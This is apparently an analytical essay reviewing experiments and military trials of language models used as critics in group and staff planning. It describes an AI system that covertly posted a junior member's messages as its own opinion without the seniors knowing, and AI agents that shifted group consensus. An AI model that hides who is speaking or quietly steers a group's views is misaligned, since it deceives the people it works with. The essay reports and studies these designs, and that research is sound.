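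A staff seldom learns how the plan it rejected would have turned out, so it will tend to judge a critic by how the planning felt, and that could decide whether the headquarters keeps using it. If a commander asks after an exercise whether the critic helped, officers who wrote a better plan because of it may say no. Satisfaction and quality also conflicted in Schweiger and colleagues' consensus groups. Experienced planners could give the headquarters a fairer answer by grading the plans without knowing which staffs had used the critic.

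The low ratings are not necessarily a fault. Every set of groups rated itself above 4 out of 5 on a task that is hard for both people and software, so slightly less confidence was probably justified. The lower opinion of teammates is more worrying for a staff, because if an officer seems unreliable in one argument, colleagues may not listen to him or her later.

The chat logs also show how the AI critic lost some groups' attention or patience. It sometimes repeated an argument until the group decided to ignore it, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." It kept asking about facts that were not in the defendant's profile and that nobody could look up, and some groups made fun of it. Its three steps took time, so a reply could arrive after the conversation had moved on. When it asked one group to consider that a defendant's latest charge was minor, a member answered impatiently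 that the man had 19 earlier crimes.

The same critic also made useful comments. It pointed out to one group that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile, and it sometimes invited quiet members to speak, although nobody had programmed it to. Participants who had stopped reading its comments would have missed both. In a headquarters, if a critic raises the harbour pilots for the fourth time after the naval officer has confirmed that they will stay, staff are less likely to read its first comment about the bridge.

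### Three seniors and one junior

The members of those groups had equal standing. In their 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues introduced rank. They recruited 96 Korean adults online, with an average age of 27 and two and a half years of work experience, and formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior got a bonus, though in the end everyone received the same pay.

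Each group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote and 20 minutes choosing a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, so the junior began each discussion outnumbered three to one. Every group made one of the decisions without AI and the other with a system built on GPT-4o. The system posted a comment after every eight messages, which gave each member time to speak about twice. It had four parts:

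- A summary agent identified the position that at least two of the four members shared, and their arguments for it.
- A conversation agent expressed some agreement with that position, then gently raised a counterargument or a question.
- A duplicate checker compared the new comment with earlier ones to prevent repetition.
- A paraphrase agent, active in only half the groups, reworded private messages from the junior and posted them as the AI's own opinion.

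In the groups with the paraphrase agent, the system also went on producing counterarguments of its own, so that nobody could tell which comments came from the junior. The seniors did not know that the private channel existed. The juniors rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
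| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

When the AI provided only counterarguments, juniors were significantly more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but were no more comfortable speaking. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out, because the AI also disagreed. Another found the atmosphere more fluid and reconsidered the seniors' point of view. The seniors' ratings changed much less.

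Relaying the junior's dissent worsened every rating in the table. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had described the design in *Amplifying Minority Voices* before any experiment, and expected it to make juniors feel safer. But the seniors often discounted the comments because they came from an AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had generated, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior watched their own argument fail and could not easily defend it without revealing who had written it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved to another subject by then. Some worried about who would be responsible if a reworded argument changed the decision.

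The relay may have led juniors to contribute more, but the evidence is weak. They typed an average of 709 characters with the relay and 578 without AI, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They sent about the same number of messages in both conditions.

The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, and Lee and colleagues measured what people thought of the decisions rather than their quality, so the bold option might have been a mistake. The experiment shows that an AI critic can make a junior happier with a process in which the seniors still usually get their way. That could be harmful in a headquarters. If the AI has already raised a doubt about the harbour pilots, a major who shares it may feel that the point has been made and stop pressing it, even though the plan hasn't changed.

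Seniors also complained that the AI had no steady position. The system was designed to attack whatever the current consensus was, so if the group had moved to the bold option, the AI would have started to question that instead. Listeners already have reason to discount assigned dissent, and a critic that changes sides gives them another reason. The instruction to withdraw an objection only for new evidence would help here too.

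### One experiment in two papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, reported similar benefits from AI counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups. These results almost certainly come from the same data as the 2026 result. With the AI, the average ratings for comfort in speaking (6.17 for seniors and 4.08 for juniors) and their standard deviations are identical in both papers. The 2025 score for satisfaction with the outcome also equals the average of two ratings in the 2026 paper. The later paper seems to have added 12 groups to test the relay, so the two papers should count as one experiment.

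Neither paper reports the starting average for the 12 juniors who used the relay, but the overlap between the papers makes it possible to calculate. The 12 juniors in the 2025 paper rated their comfort in speaking at 3.67 without AI, and all 24 juniors in the 2026 paper averaged 4.25, so the 12 who used the relay must have started at about 4.83. Their fall to 3.17 was therefore larger than the table suggests. Ratings from the juniors who had only the AI's counterarguments rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but Lee and colleagues found that this increase was not significant. With 12 juniors in each group, a few unusual people could shift any of these averages.

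The 2025 paper also quotes a senior who at first found the AI useful for prompting thought but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. The duplicate checker was running, so repetition cannot be the whole reason. The AI commented every eight messages whether or not there was anything useful to add, which may be enough to make people stop reading its comments.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest having each member write a short reply or quickly update their ratings before the group closes a decision. They also suggest timing the AI's questions for when a group is converging quickly or about to vote. For the evacuation, each section head could write one line about the pilots before the decision briefing. That would make a good objection harder to ignore, but it would take just as much time when the objection was poor.

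### Groups with a right answer to find

Researchers can measure decision quality with a hidden-profile task, such as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' hiring case, in which group members have to pool their facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a hiring task of this kind with 138 groups of three. A language model messaged some groups as a whole and wrote to each member privately in others. In both cases, it summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and played devil's advocate. Of the groups without the model, 32.6% agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% of those with it.

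This is the best evidence so far that a model joining a discussion can improve a group's decision, and the gain is large. But it's impossible to tell how much the devil's advocacy contributed. In a hidden profile, members of the group already know the missing facts, so prompting a quiet member to speak might produce most of the improvement on its own. That would still be useful to a staff, for example when an engineer knows about a problem with a bridge but nobody has asked.

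In an earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got the least active members to participate more, so groups shared more information, but they did not choose the right city significantly more often. Human facilitators did not improve the choice either. The devil's advocacy might explain why the 2026 groups did better, but so might a different model, an easier task or the smaller groups. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the 2026 experiment with the devil's advocate switched off.

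### When several AIs agree

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to advice from several AIs, as a staff with several AI critics would have to. Working alone, 348 Japanese crowdworkers each made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Their first answers were right 64% of the time. After each first answer, they saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time.

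Three advisers were better than one for income (73.7% of final answers right, compared with 70.6%) and for dating, but made no significant difference for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the three subjects.

How far the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The following figures are from the people with three advisers, in cases where their own first answer was right and most of the AIs were wrong:

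| Prediction | Kept their right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept it when one AI agreed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI thus helped many more people stand by a correct judgement, as Nemeth's argument about human majorities would suggest. But it also made people less likely to follow good advice. When people were wrong about income and most of the AIs were right, 90% switched to the right answer if the panel was unanimous, compared with 46% if one AI dissented. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy.

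People may follow a unanimous panel because they treat its agreement as evidence, rather than because they feel social pressure. Agreement is good evidence if the advisers are independent, and some participants described simply counting votes. Reported pressure was also low, with averages between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. But other participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, and Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that both motives played a role.

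But the advisers in this experiment were not independent, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases, and AI critics' objections overlap too. Officers facing a unanimous panel could therefore drop a sound plan over what amounts to a single opinion. The experiment tested recommenders advising individuals, so its figures will not carry over exactly to critics of a staff plan. A staff can still guard against the effect by showing officers any dissenting critique instead of a merged verdict.

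In a further test, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. It would probably not make officers in a headquarters listen to an AI critic they were ignoring either. Several people in the junior-and-senior experiment said they might have paid more attention to comments from a human, but a staff would have to deceive its own officers into thinking the AI was human to get that effect.

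A large number of AI agents may sway a group even though people tend to discount AI comments. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups that mixed people with AI agents. People were less willing to adopt wording they believed an AI had written, but more willing to adopt wording close to the group's norm. As the share of agents grew, the group's wording became more uniform and the pressure to conform increased. Ten officers can easily ignore one AI critic, but if three officers worked with ten AI agents, the agents might determine which view the group treats as normal.

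### From online groups to a headquarters

None of these experiments used a military staff. Most of the people who judged defendants in groups were between 18 and 24, and Chiang and colleagues warn against applying their results to experts who know each other and work together for a long time. However, online experiments can use many groups and assign them at random. No army could set 120 staffs the same problem and vary only the critic, so these experiments are a good way to compare designs. If relaying dissent through an AI makes juniors feel ignored when only a small bonus is at stake, a headquarters should have strong evidence of its own before trying this.

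These experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect under real rank. A major who contradicts a general risks much more than a bonus, so a protected channel could help more. Lee and colleagues allow that their relay might still help in closed or strongly hierarchical organisations. But anonymity is harder to keep on a staff, where each officer has a speciality. If an AI comment explained how tugs bring a ferry alongside, everyone would suspect it came from the naval officer. The channel also could not stay secret for long. Once a general knew that some of the AI's comments came from subordinates, the general might take all of them more seriously or try to work out who wrote them. No experiment has tested which would happen.

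Officers also know their subject, unlike people guessing whether a stranger will reoffend, so they should be quicker to recognise a foolish objection and better able to check a plausible one. But they are probably more attached to their plan, which would make a critic of the majority even less effective than the GPT-3.5 critic was.

These experiments differ from a military headquarters most in who decides. The groups judging defendants decided each case by majority vote, and the seniors and juniors chose together. In a headquarters the commander decides, often after a briefing that leaves out most of the staff's discussion. An AI critic could improve that discussion and still have no effect on the plan, as the human red team found at Central Command. A more useful experiment would give staffs of mixed rank a plan with known weaknesses, such as the evacuation, and record whether each weakness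 reached the commander and what the commander did about it. It would also have to last for days, since at least one senior began to ignore the AI within a 20-minute discussion.

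## Reports from staff colleges, exercises and units

No armed force seems to have published an experiment of that kind. Staff colleges and units have described how officers used language models in exercises and, at US Forces Japan, in real planning. Officers used most of the models for general tasks, such as summarising documents or proposing a plan. They used only a few to help criticise a plan, and used those for other work as well.

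| Trial | AI | What it did | Record of the results | Comparison with planning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps Command and Staff College, 2024–25 | A tool that works with various language models | General planning help | Student surveys and the vendor's usage data | None |
| US Army War College, July 2025 | Donovan, running GPT-4o | Proposed plans and policies | Researchers' observations | None reported |
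| US Forces Japan, described in February 2026 | Mainly Claude Sonnet | Drafted rival accounts of the command's role | One planner's essay | None |
| US Army Command and General Staff College, described in 2026 | Claude | Judged which plan the enemy was following | An article by a student and a professor | None |
| 3rd Mobile Brigade at Fort Polk, April 2026 | Bots that staff sections built on language models | Drafted orders and questioned the plan | The commander's press briefing and an article by three staff officers | Only with what brigades usually manage |

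Most of the people who described these trials had run them or taken part, so they knew them well but were also judging their own work.

### Questions about a brigade's plan

The clearest example of a model used as a critic comes from the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, where the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought a simulated enemy in April 2026. *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) contains the transcript of a press briefing by the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. Bell said the brigade had given language models Army doctrine and its own procedures, and that each staff section had built its own bot.

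Bell found AI extremely helpful for mission analysis, but the staff did not use it to write the commander's intent or develop courses of action. Bell said the staff could use AI to "Red Team" a course of action, and reporters interpreted this remark differently. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reported that the brigade did use AI to look for weaknesses in its courses of action, while Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reported only that AI could test them. Both articles rely on the same briefing, so neither confirms the other.

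Better confirmation comes from three captains who wrote for the Modern War Institute about the executive officer's AI-generated questions. One of the questions was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The captains do not date their rotation, but it is almost certainly the same one, because they served in the same brigade at the same training centre and also kept AI out of course-of-action development.

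AI helped criticise a plan, at least by raising questions about it. But neither Bell nor the captains describe a question that led the staff to change anything. The questions also came after the staff had built the plan, which is late to challenge its assumptions.

Bell and the captains give different reasons for keeping AI out of course-of-action development. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This reason may no longer apply as models improve. It also counts against using them as critics, since a model that misreads a hillside will misjudge a plan to attack over it. The captains argue that the commander and staff should decide where to concentrate forces and what risk to accept, which would still be true if a model read maps perfectly. A model's mistakes also do less harm when it acts as a critic, because officers can drop a foolish question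 during the meeting, while a bad plan may reach the battalions.

AI may have done more for criticism at Fort Polk by saving time. The plans officer talked through one operation for about twenty minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had written a first draft of the order from the transcript. According to Bell, faster drafting let the staff spend an average of just over four hours on wargaming, so officers had more time to look for faults themselves.

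Bell also said that the order for the defence was ready 72 hours early and that the defence held. Brigades usually publish this order around when the enemy's scouts set out. But Bell did not say how long other brigades spend on wargaming. This brigade also had more than 500 drones, and the enemy never found its command posts. One rotation cannot show how much AI contributed. The captains add that their tools worked on an unclassified network with a good connection, which a headquarters at war may not have.

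### Disagreement without a devil's advocate

In two other trials, models gave planners something to disagree with, although nobody had told the models to object. US Forces Japan, the American military headquarters there, has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance and carry out policy and diplomacy. Its planners used AI to work out how these duties fit together, as Denzel (2026) describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. They worked mostly on classified networks, where they used Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. They also tried Ask Sage, which offers models from several companies.

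The models produced one tidy account of the command's role after another. Each fit some of the command's duties but distorted others. New accounts took little effort to produce, so the planners could compare several and ask why each failed. They eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single account and accept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

Here the models supplied the alternatives and the planners criticised them, which resembles dialectical inquiry more than devil's advocacy. AI critics tend to concentrate on details, and this approach could compensate for that. If the evacuation staff asked a model for three different ways to get the civilians out, one might use the coast road to the border, and the staff would then have to explain why it had chosen the port.

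Denzel attributes the accounts' failure to the nature of the mission and says better prompts or data would not have helped. That may be right, but a weak model would also produce accounts that fail. No other group tackled the problem without AI, so it is unclear whether the planners would have arrived at three roles anyway. Denzel has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a decision, and recommends that they show the commander where each AI-generated account breaks down, in a form others can audit.

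A group of students at the Command and General Staff College had no intelligence officer and had Claude do that work, but they disagreed with it about the enemy. Noll and McConnell (2026) describe the case in *Designing AI Integration*, an article in the Army's *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin*. McConnell is also one of the two people who proposed the "Chief Skeptic".

The students had to decide which of five plans the enemy was following. They gave Claude the scenario documents and templates for staff products, and told it to cite its sources and to ask for clarification when information was missing or contradictory. The exercise then supplied 40 pieces of news. Claude assessed each one, and after about every ten it updated a spreadsheet for the students to debate. When they disagreed with an assessment, they challenged Claude to prove it.

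Claude's final estimates were 60–65% for one plan and 30–35% for another. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to the plan Claude rated less likely. They chose not to correct Claude's weighting, so they had a contrary view to compare with their own.

Unlike a devil's advocate, Claude could have agreed with the students if it had weighed the evidence as they did, so its disagreement was a reason to look at the evidence again. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the enemy was really following, so it is hard to say whether Claude's view deserved that attention. They conclude that the sparring improved the students' critical thinking, but they had no comparison group without AI and report no test of the students.

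Two schools have used models to question how planners understand a problem before they try to solve it. The Marshall Center's *Strategic Competition and Russia* (2026) describes a class in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany, in which participants used commercial models to find hidden assumptions and blind spots in how they had defined a problem. Jensen and Tadross's article in War on the Rocks describes an earlier exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Volunteers from Scale AI adapted the exercise so that a model could help planners ask questions about deterring an adversary. Both were closer to lessons than to measured trials, but they put the questioning at the start of planning, when assumptions are easiest to change.

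### "The machine said it was okay"

A team at the US Army War College got into difficulty by asking an AI for a plan first. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game about US Army Pacific played on 18 July 2025 by officers on a course for theatre-army staffs. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of lessons from earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the organisers allowed it.

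Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised the plan was flawed. One of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe this as both anchoring and automation bias. The remark is a clear case of over-reliance, since the team had already found the flaw, but it came from only one officer. The evidence of anchoring is weaker. The officers kept the plan for half an hour, but people also cling to plans they have written themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say how long a team without AI took to find a similar mistake.

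The incident still gives some support to the practice at Fort Polk, where officers drafted first. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise advise planners to think about a problem before they show it to an AI. They also advise planners to work without the AI if it begins to weaken their understanding of the plan, until they recover that understanding.

Using Donovan as a critic would probably not have prevented the mistake. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes its faults in a week-long secret war game held two months earlier. Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and could not recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. An abstract in the US Army War College's *Issue Papers* calls the game the first classified war game on war plans at the theatre-army level.

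If the officers had written their own plan and asked Donovan whether they had enough ships and fuel, these faults might have led it to approve a plan that could not work. Relying on "The machine said it was okay" would then have been more dangerous, because the officers would have thought their plan had been checked.

Wilcox and Pfaff report that the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not fund further development, so Donovan's performance did not improve. Other tools have since become better suited to such calculations. For example, the Claude set-up at Leavenworth could run code, which lets a model calculate a travel time instead of guessing it.

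### Why nobody mentioned Taiwan

In another War College exercise, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The students' policy was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But they left out Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention, and Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. The lead facilitator noticed and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it became a less popular subject in the news.

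Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that generative AI can reason inductively, by predicting from earlier cases, but cannot reason abductively. By abduction they mean drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent, although philosophers usually mean inferring the best explanation of some evidence. They argue that no amount of prompting will get unforeseen insights out of a model with this limit.

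The exercise does not support that conclusion. Governments, journalists and academics have discussed a crisis over Taiwan for decades, and GPT-4o must have been trained on a good deal of that writing. Donovan's failure to bring up such a well-known subject is weak evidence of how it would handle an unprecedented one. The students also failed to bring it up, and nobody would conclude that they were incapable of abduction.

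Wilcox and Metcalf also do not report that anyone asked Donovan what the policy had left out. Asking "Which places could this policy affect that it does not mention?" would have tested their explanation. If Donovan had then named Taiwan, the problem would have been the prompt. They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. An earlier War College article for the Modern War Institute made the more defensible claim that AI models will suppress novelty "without proper implementation".

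A discovery made shortly before the exercise also counts against Wilcox and Metcalf's stronger claim. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose computer programs and automatic tests select the best ones to build on. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method requires.

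*MA-Bench* is a better guide than AlphaEvolve to whether a model would notice a missing subject in a policy paper, and its models supplied only a third of the points they had to infer. AlphaEvolve's success does not show that a model would notice such a gap, because automatic tests can check a multiplication method but not a policy towards China. A staff should expect an AI critic to miss some subjects that nobody mentions, but not assume that it always will. The staff can directly ask both the critic and an experienced outsider what the paper omits. At the War College, the facilitator noticed the gap because of what earlier classes had written.

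### Checkpoints in the planning process

An AI critic is useful only if officers consult it, and students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College often found that they did not need their AI tool. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report on the college's 2024–25 academic year in *Human-Machine Planning*. In four of the five planning exercises, a few students had a tool that worked with various language models. The college surveyed them, and the vendor could see how often they used the tool.

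The students used the language model most during mission analysis, when planners are still gathering ideas. They used it less in later steps, but those who continued reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence led to better results. Students who were already getting good answers may also have had more reason to persist.

In small groups, students turned to one another instead of the tool to settle questions, debate options and improve drafts. They also used the tool less when they worked in their own fields. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when an exercise assigned him to be a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked within their own specialities, and those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant.

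Asking an AI about an unfamiliar specialty is sensible for basic facts but a poor way to get criticism of a plan. An artillery officer acting as a supply planner may be unable to tell whether a fuel shortage the AI identifies is real or invented. A supply expert could recognize an invented shortage but is less likely to consult the AI.

Chapa and Cantu conclude that planning teams must change to benefit from AI. They propose fixed checkpoints in the planning process where the team would have to use AI to test its assumptions and refine its ideas, such as during initial mission analysis, comparison of courses of action, and risk assessment. Team leaders would prepare prompts in advance. A few trained members would coach the rest, because students who started out enthusiastic but inexperienced soon became frustrated.

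The case for checkpoints is that staffs will skip an optional critic out of habit. A team that is working well together sees no need to stop for criticism, and one that has agreed too early may see even less. A checkpoint schedules the criticism, so no officer has to suggest it.

The students may have been right to prefer one another to the tool. Their colleagues knew the exercise and could argue back, and Chapa and Cantu do not show that teams which ignored the tool wrote worse plans. The college did not judge the trial by the quality of the plans, so its data cannot show whether compulsory use would improve them. The trial led to the recommendation for checkpoints but did not test them. Officers who have to consult a critic may paste in the plan, file the reply and change nothing.

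A small checkpoint would be harder to turn into a formality. The evacuation staff could stop once, before the commander approves the mission analysis, and ask the model to challenge each planning assumption. Each objection would go to the officer who knows the subject, who would write one line about what they had checked and whether anything had changed. If the staff waited until it was comparing courses of action, all of them might depend on the port, and acting on the same objection would take much more work. After several exercises, the unit could use the written lines to see how often an objection had changed a plan, and drop the checkpoint if none had.

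### NATO and British trials

European headquarters have mostly tested other uses of AI. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. When AI ran the game by itself, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When it worked with people, it taught the rules well but applied them inaccurately. It did significantly better in the last phase, after the organisers gave it the rules in a structured format.

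The centre tested AI as an umpire, assistant, player and scenario writer, but did not ask it to criticise a staff's plan. The result about format may still be useful when a model is used as a critic. For instance, the evacuation staff could give the model the ferry sailings as a table instead of a paragraph.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes tools in NATO's version of Maven that write events for exercises and propose the enemy's responses. During the exercise Loyal Leda 2026, a small team also tried an AI agent that helped write events for the unscripted part of play. NATO is planning to compare AI-assisted work with its current methods. Possible measures include the time taken to write events, the speed of responses during play and the workload of exercise staff, and experts will judge whether the enemy's actions are credible. These measures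 suit tools that write exercises, but a critic that improved a plan by making officers stop and think would score badly on most of them.

Soldier (2026), the British Army's magazine, describes an exercise on an abandoned platform beneath London's Charing Cross station, where staff of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps used software called Asgard Decide. They used it, for example, to reduce 1,000 images of enemy targets to the 20 that mattered. The magazine presents the software as a way to make decisions faster and doesn't mention using it to question a plan. Israeli, Australian and Asian armed forces seem to have published no trials of a model as a critic, though they may have run some in secret.

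### Comparisons with staffs that had no AI

Armed forces that have compared AI with unaided staffs have mostly tested how well it produces plans and analysis. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system wrote courses of action in less than a minute and scored 97% for viability (whether the plans could work within limits such as fuel and available forces). Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. Richards and Arrington (2026) note in *The Machine Staff* that the vendor had cleaned up the data before the software received it and that the trial lasted two weeks. An operator described the output as an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

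This result seems to contradict Bell's view that AI is bad at developing courses of action, but the tasks were probably quite different. Fuel and available aircraft are easier to record in a spreadsheet than the terrain over which a brigade attacks.

For problems that fit into a spreadsheet, the Nellis figures are a serious challenge to the idea of using AI only as a critic. If AI could do as well without the vendor's preparation, a staff that used it only to criticise would start from much worse options. But viability is a low standard, because a plan can stay within its fuel limits and still depend on a false assumption about an ally.

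Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the Command and General Staff College in which a staff of 14 students without AI and a team of two students with AI agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform both carried out mission analysis. The comparison is a fair test of whether two people with AI can do the work of fourteen, but it cannot isolate the effect of the AI because the size of the staff also changed.

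A smaller staff also has fewer people who might sincerely disagree. Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but would leave the part that coordinates the work largely intact. They warn that too small a staff would cope badly with losses in combat. If armies cut further than Richards and Arrington propose, a commander could be left with an AI critic and very few people to raise objections.

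Other American trials also used language models for general assistance. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a college exercise in which a language model stood in for the headquarters above the students' own. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes soldiers' experiments with COA-GPT, a research tool that generates and compares options.

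Scale AI, which makes Donovan, complains that AI wargaming pilots produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. The company would profit from more experiments, but the published trials support its complaint.

A single-blind test would be a better method, and Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon included one, with several commands, in its ninth Global Information Dominance Experiment. In that test, one team of staff officers used an AI for logistics and another did not. A test of AI critics could work the same way. Some teams would plan with an AI critic, some with an AI that recommends a plan and some with no AI, and judges would grade the plans without knowing which teams had written them. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to choose one headquarters as a testbed for new staff designs, and the Pentagon could run the comparison there.
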